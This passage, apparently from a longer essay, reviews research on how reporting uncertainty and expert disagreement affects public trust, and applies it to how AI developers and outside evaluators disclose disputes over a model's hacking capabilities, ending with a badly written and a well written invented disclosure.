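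People can react to disclosure in opposite ways even when its average effect is near zero. In three studies of between 180 and 272 participants each, Johnson and Slovic (1995), in *Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, gave people in Eugene, Oregon, simulated news stories about an environmental hazard, some with a range of risk estimates. Some participants saw the agency's discussion of uncertainty as a sign of honesty, and some saw it as a sign of incompetence. The perceived honesty did not seem to make up for doubts about competence.

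Participants also found a very low risk estimate, such as one in a million, less credible than one in a thousand. People may therefore doubt a developer that reports a very low risk, whether or not it discloses a dispute. These were early studies of people in one town, and Johnson and Slovic treated the results as needing confirmation.

Prior beliefs may explain some of the variation. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected people to have less trust in evidence that fits their beliefs when the communicator adds uncertainty to it. Uncertainty might instead increase their trust in evidence they dislike. For example, someone who already thinks AI is dangerous might trust a reassuring risk report more if it includes some uncertainty. However, van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern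 for immigration statistics. People's attitudes to immigration affected how much they trusted the figures, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies had individually found no significant effect. The fear that any admission of uncertainty will destroy a source's credibility therefore has little support, though open disagreement between experts is a harder case.

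### Why disagreement does worse than a range

In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) sorted 68 experiments with a total of 38,947 participants by the type of uncertainty that people read about. Numerical ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. Most negative effects came from experiments in which experts or studies contradicted each other, and the review found no case in which disagreement had a positive effect overall.

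The contrast is smaller than it looks. The pooled results from van der Bles and colleagues include a small but significant loss of trust in numbers given with a range. The review also counts several different outcomes as negative. In 10 of the 17 articles it lists as showing a negative effect of disagreement, readers came to think that the experts were less certain, which is the correct conclusion when experts disagree. Only four of the 17 reported that the message or its source lost credibility.

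The loss also seems to be small. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* and estimated the effect of disagreement at *d* = −0.12, which is a chance of about 53% on the scale in the earlier table. The effect may also depend on the subject. Gustafson and Rice (2019) tested 2,247 Americans in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* and found that disagreement had some negative effects for climate change, but not for dangerous machinery or labels on genetically modified food.

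Disagreement between experts lowers trust more than a range does, plausibly for several reasons. A range usually comes from one source, and it can be accurate without any expert being mistaken. When two experts contradict each other, the reader learns that someone qualified rejects the claim, which is direct evidence against it.

People also seem to dislike conflict among experts more than shared doubt. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which people read about a possible link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. They found sources less credible when half of the experts asserted the link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that it was uncertain. Both versions gave readers good reason to be unsure about the link, but only the first showed experts rejecting each other's conclusions.

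Readers may also average the experts' views. In the hacking example, a reader who averaged 20% and 55% would get 37.5% and conclude that the model was just below the 40% threshold. Neither side believes this figure. If the evaluator gave the model more attempts at each task, the average does not describe any test that anyone ran.

Finally, readers look for an explanation of the dispute, and they may choose one that reflects badly on the experts. Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, asked 342 Americans about 56 forecasts on subjects such as crime, health and terrorism. Each person rated seven forecasts on how often experts disagree, how competent and biased the experts are, and how complex and random the subject is. The researchers then looked at which ratings were correlated.

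| Group | What went with more perceived disagreement |
|---|---|
| Lower scores on reasoning and number tests | Less competent experts |
| Little knowledge of the subject, by their own account | Less competent experts |
| More knowledge of the subject, by their own account | More biased experts |
| Higher scores on reasoning and number tests | A more complex and random subject, and more biased experts |

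These are correlations, so people who already distrust experts may assume that experts disagree a lot. The participants also rated disagreement in general rather than reading about a particular dispute. But the results suggest that many people will not attribute a dispute to the difficulty of the subject unless someone explains it.

For AI, the suspicion of bias is partly reasonable because developers have a commercial interest in the result. A disclosure should therefore give the technical reason for a dispute and say who paid each assessor.

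Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, concluded that modest amounts of dissent among experts reduced support for the policy. In two survey experiments with 3,331 participants, they varied the level of expert agreement, for example 60%, 80% or 98%. They measured support and not trust, so their result does not show that people thought less of the scientists.

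Gustafson and Rice add that the reaction depended on how much people already trusted scientists. When more experts agreed, people with high trust supported the policy more, while those with low trust supported it less, perhaps because near-unanimity made them suspect collusion. A risk report that everyone endorses might therefore fail to persuade the people who distrust AI companies most.

Agreement percentages can mislead in AI safety because so few bodies assess each model. If a developer, a nonprofit and a government institute examine a model and one dissents, agreement is 67%. That figure could suggest a deeply divided field when only one organisation disagrees. A write-up should list the three organisations and what each examined.

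### What researchers have asked about AI

Polls cited in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggest that Americans would rather have AI systems evaluated by independent experts than by the companies themselves, or even by the government directly. The polls do not show whether people would believe an independent expert who contradicted a company, or whether the disagreement would lower their trust in the company, the expert, or both.

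*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that a developer that volunteers for outside review may build a stronger reputation in the long term. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it on an audience. A review that finds nothing wrong and one that ends in a public dispute could also have opposite effects on the developer's reputation.

Surveys of trust in AI companies would not settle the matter either. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) averages answers to three questions about how far people trust the companies, whether they think the creators put safety over profits, and whether they think the creators can control all versions of their AI. On the last two, "no" scores 1, "not sure" scores 4 and "yes" scores 7. Someone who is unsure because they have never thought about the question therefore gets the same score as someone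 who has weighed the evidence and is undecided. If the average fell after a developer disclosed a serious objection, the survey could not show whether people had overreacted or learned something true.

The results on numerical ranges probably apply best to AI, because researchers have replicated them across several topics and countries, and many AI findings are also numbers. The results on disagreement are a weaker guide. In most of the experiments, the experts were scientists or officials with no product to sell, while a dispute over an AI model often sets a company against its critic. Most participants also read one short text and responded immediately. Regulators and journalists read longer documents, see several over time and can ask questions, so they may react differently from the general public.

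A better experiment would test whether disclosure helps people distinguish sound risk reports from weak ones. Researchers could write one report of each kind, prepare versions with and without an evaluator's objection, and show each of the four versions to a separate group. If disclosure helps, the objection should lower trust in the weak report more than in the sound one.

The study would need roughly 8,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 between two effects at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a single effect of that size takes about 2 × 2.8² / 0.12², or 1,090, people in each of two groups. Detecting a difference of that size between two effects takes four groups with twice as many people in each, or about 2,180. Kerr and colleagues recruited more than 8,700 people, so a government institute or a group of developers could afford the study.

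### How well the evidence supports each norm

Numerical ranges have the strongest experimental support. A source can use them to admit uncertainty while losing almost no credibility. But not every disagreement should be reported as a range. "Between 20% and 55%" is a fair summary when two assessors are estimating the same quantity, but it is misleading when they accept each other's figures and disagree about which one to compare with the threshold.

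There is moderate evidence that disclosing uncertainty early limits the loss of trust when findings later change. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues showed 800 people an invented statement by a health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. When the finding later changed, the authority lost less trust if it had communicated uncertainty at the start. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports a similar result from Batteux and colleagues. When a vaccine proved less effective than a government representative had said, trust fell less among people who had first heard an uncertain message.

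Both experiments concern one authority's uncertainty about a vaccine, not a dispute exposed by an outsider. They still resemble the case in which METR pointed out the doubts that Anthropic had left out of its public August report. Nobody seems to have measured how this affected trust in Anthropic. Early disclosure also keeps people from suspecting that silence means bad news.

People can also lose trust when they feel they were not told enough. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. About 35% said that scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and of these, 61% felt that key information was missing. This is weak evidence that missing information caused the scepticism, because people who already distrust a vaccine may look for reasons afterwards.

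The evidence for joint statements is promising but indirect. The aluminium research suggests that experts keep more credibility when they agree about what is uncertain than when they issue opposite verdicts. A joint statement, like those EU food law requires, can bring a dispute somewhat closer to that kind of agreement by starting with what both sides accept. But the experts in that research did agree that the matter was uncertain. If a developer is sure its model is safe and an evaluator is sure it is not, a statement that "both sides recognise the uncertainty" would be false.

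Little direct evidence supports a developer's reply, but there is some evidence about who should disclose a problem first. In a 2022 study by Ratcliff and Wicke, summarised in Torres Vera's *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, audiences saw researchers as more objective when the researchers disclosed uncertainty in their own work, and trusted the research less when outside scientists pointed it out. An earlier experiment by Jensen, described in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, also found more trust in scientists who disclosed their own uncertainty. The evidence is mixed, because Jensen and colleagues later found that trust in the medical profession rose when unaffiliated researchers raised the doubts.

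A developer probably does better to describe an evaluator's objection in its own report than to answer it after the evaluator publishes. However, a developer could appear candid by disclosing a mild objection while leaving out a serious one, so the evaluator should approve the description. A right of reply is still worth having because it can correct errors, whatever its effect on trust.

Giving reasons for the disagreement has the weakest support as a way to preserve trust. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments on public health information. People trusted the information less when they learned that the evidence behind it was weak or of uncertain quality, and adding a reason did not change this. There is a little evidence that a different kind of explanation helps. Flemming and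 colleagues found that people no longer saw tentative findings as less credible after reading a message arguing that it is acceptable for research to be tentative.

Publishers should give the reasons for a disagreement even if doing so leaves readers' average trust unchanged. Without them, readers cannot work out which side is more likely to be right, and they may assume that someone is incompetent or biased. Schneider and colleagues measured whether people trusted the information, which is different from whether they could judge a dispute.

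### One disclosure, written badly and well

Both versions below are invented and describe the hacking example. The first version is bad:

> Experts disagree about our model's cyber capabilities, and the true figure could be higher or lower than our estimate. We value our external partners' feedback and remain confident that the model is safe to release.

A reader cannot tell who disagrees, by how much, or whether the disagreement matters. The second sentence is almost the same as the vague warning that lowered trust most in the experiments. In the last sentence, the company asks for trust without giving a reason, and a sceptical reader will probably guess that it is hiding something.

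The second version is better:

> The developer and the evaluator agree that the model completes about 20% of the hacking tasks with one attempt at each (range 14% to 26%) and about 55% with ten attempts (range 48% to 62%). They disagree about which figure to compare with the developer's 40% threshold for stronger safeguards. The developer uses one attempt because it expects defenders to notice a failed attack. The evaluator uses ten because attackers can practise on a copy of the target. The developer has not added the stronger safeguards. It will review this decision by 1 March, after an outside security firm reports on how often attackers practise this way. The developer paid for the evaluator's work. Both organisations approved this statement.

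The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for a test of 200 tasks. Neither includes 40%, so repeating the same test would probably not settle the dispute. Because each figure comes with its number of attempts, readers have less reason to average the two. They also learn early that the two sides accept each other's measurements, which makes it harder to blame the dispute on incompetence.

The better version could still lower trust in the developer's decision more than the bad one does, because readers learn from it that the evaluator has a specific objection and that the safeguards are not in place. If attackers do practise on copies, that loss of trust is deserved, and rewriting the statement to avoid it would make the disclosure worse.

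Before publishing, the two sides can check whether readers understand the statement by asking 20 people outside the field what the dispute is about and whether the stronger safeguards are in place. If one reader in five misunderstands a sentence, the chance that all 20 understand it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. A test this small can reveal a misleading sentence, but it cannot measure a slight change in trust.
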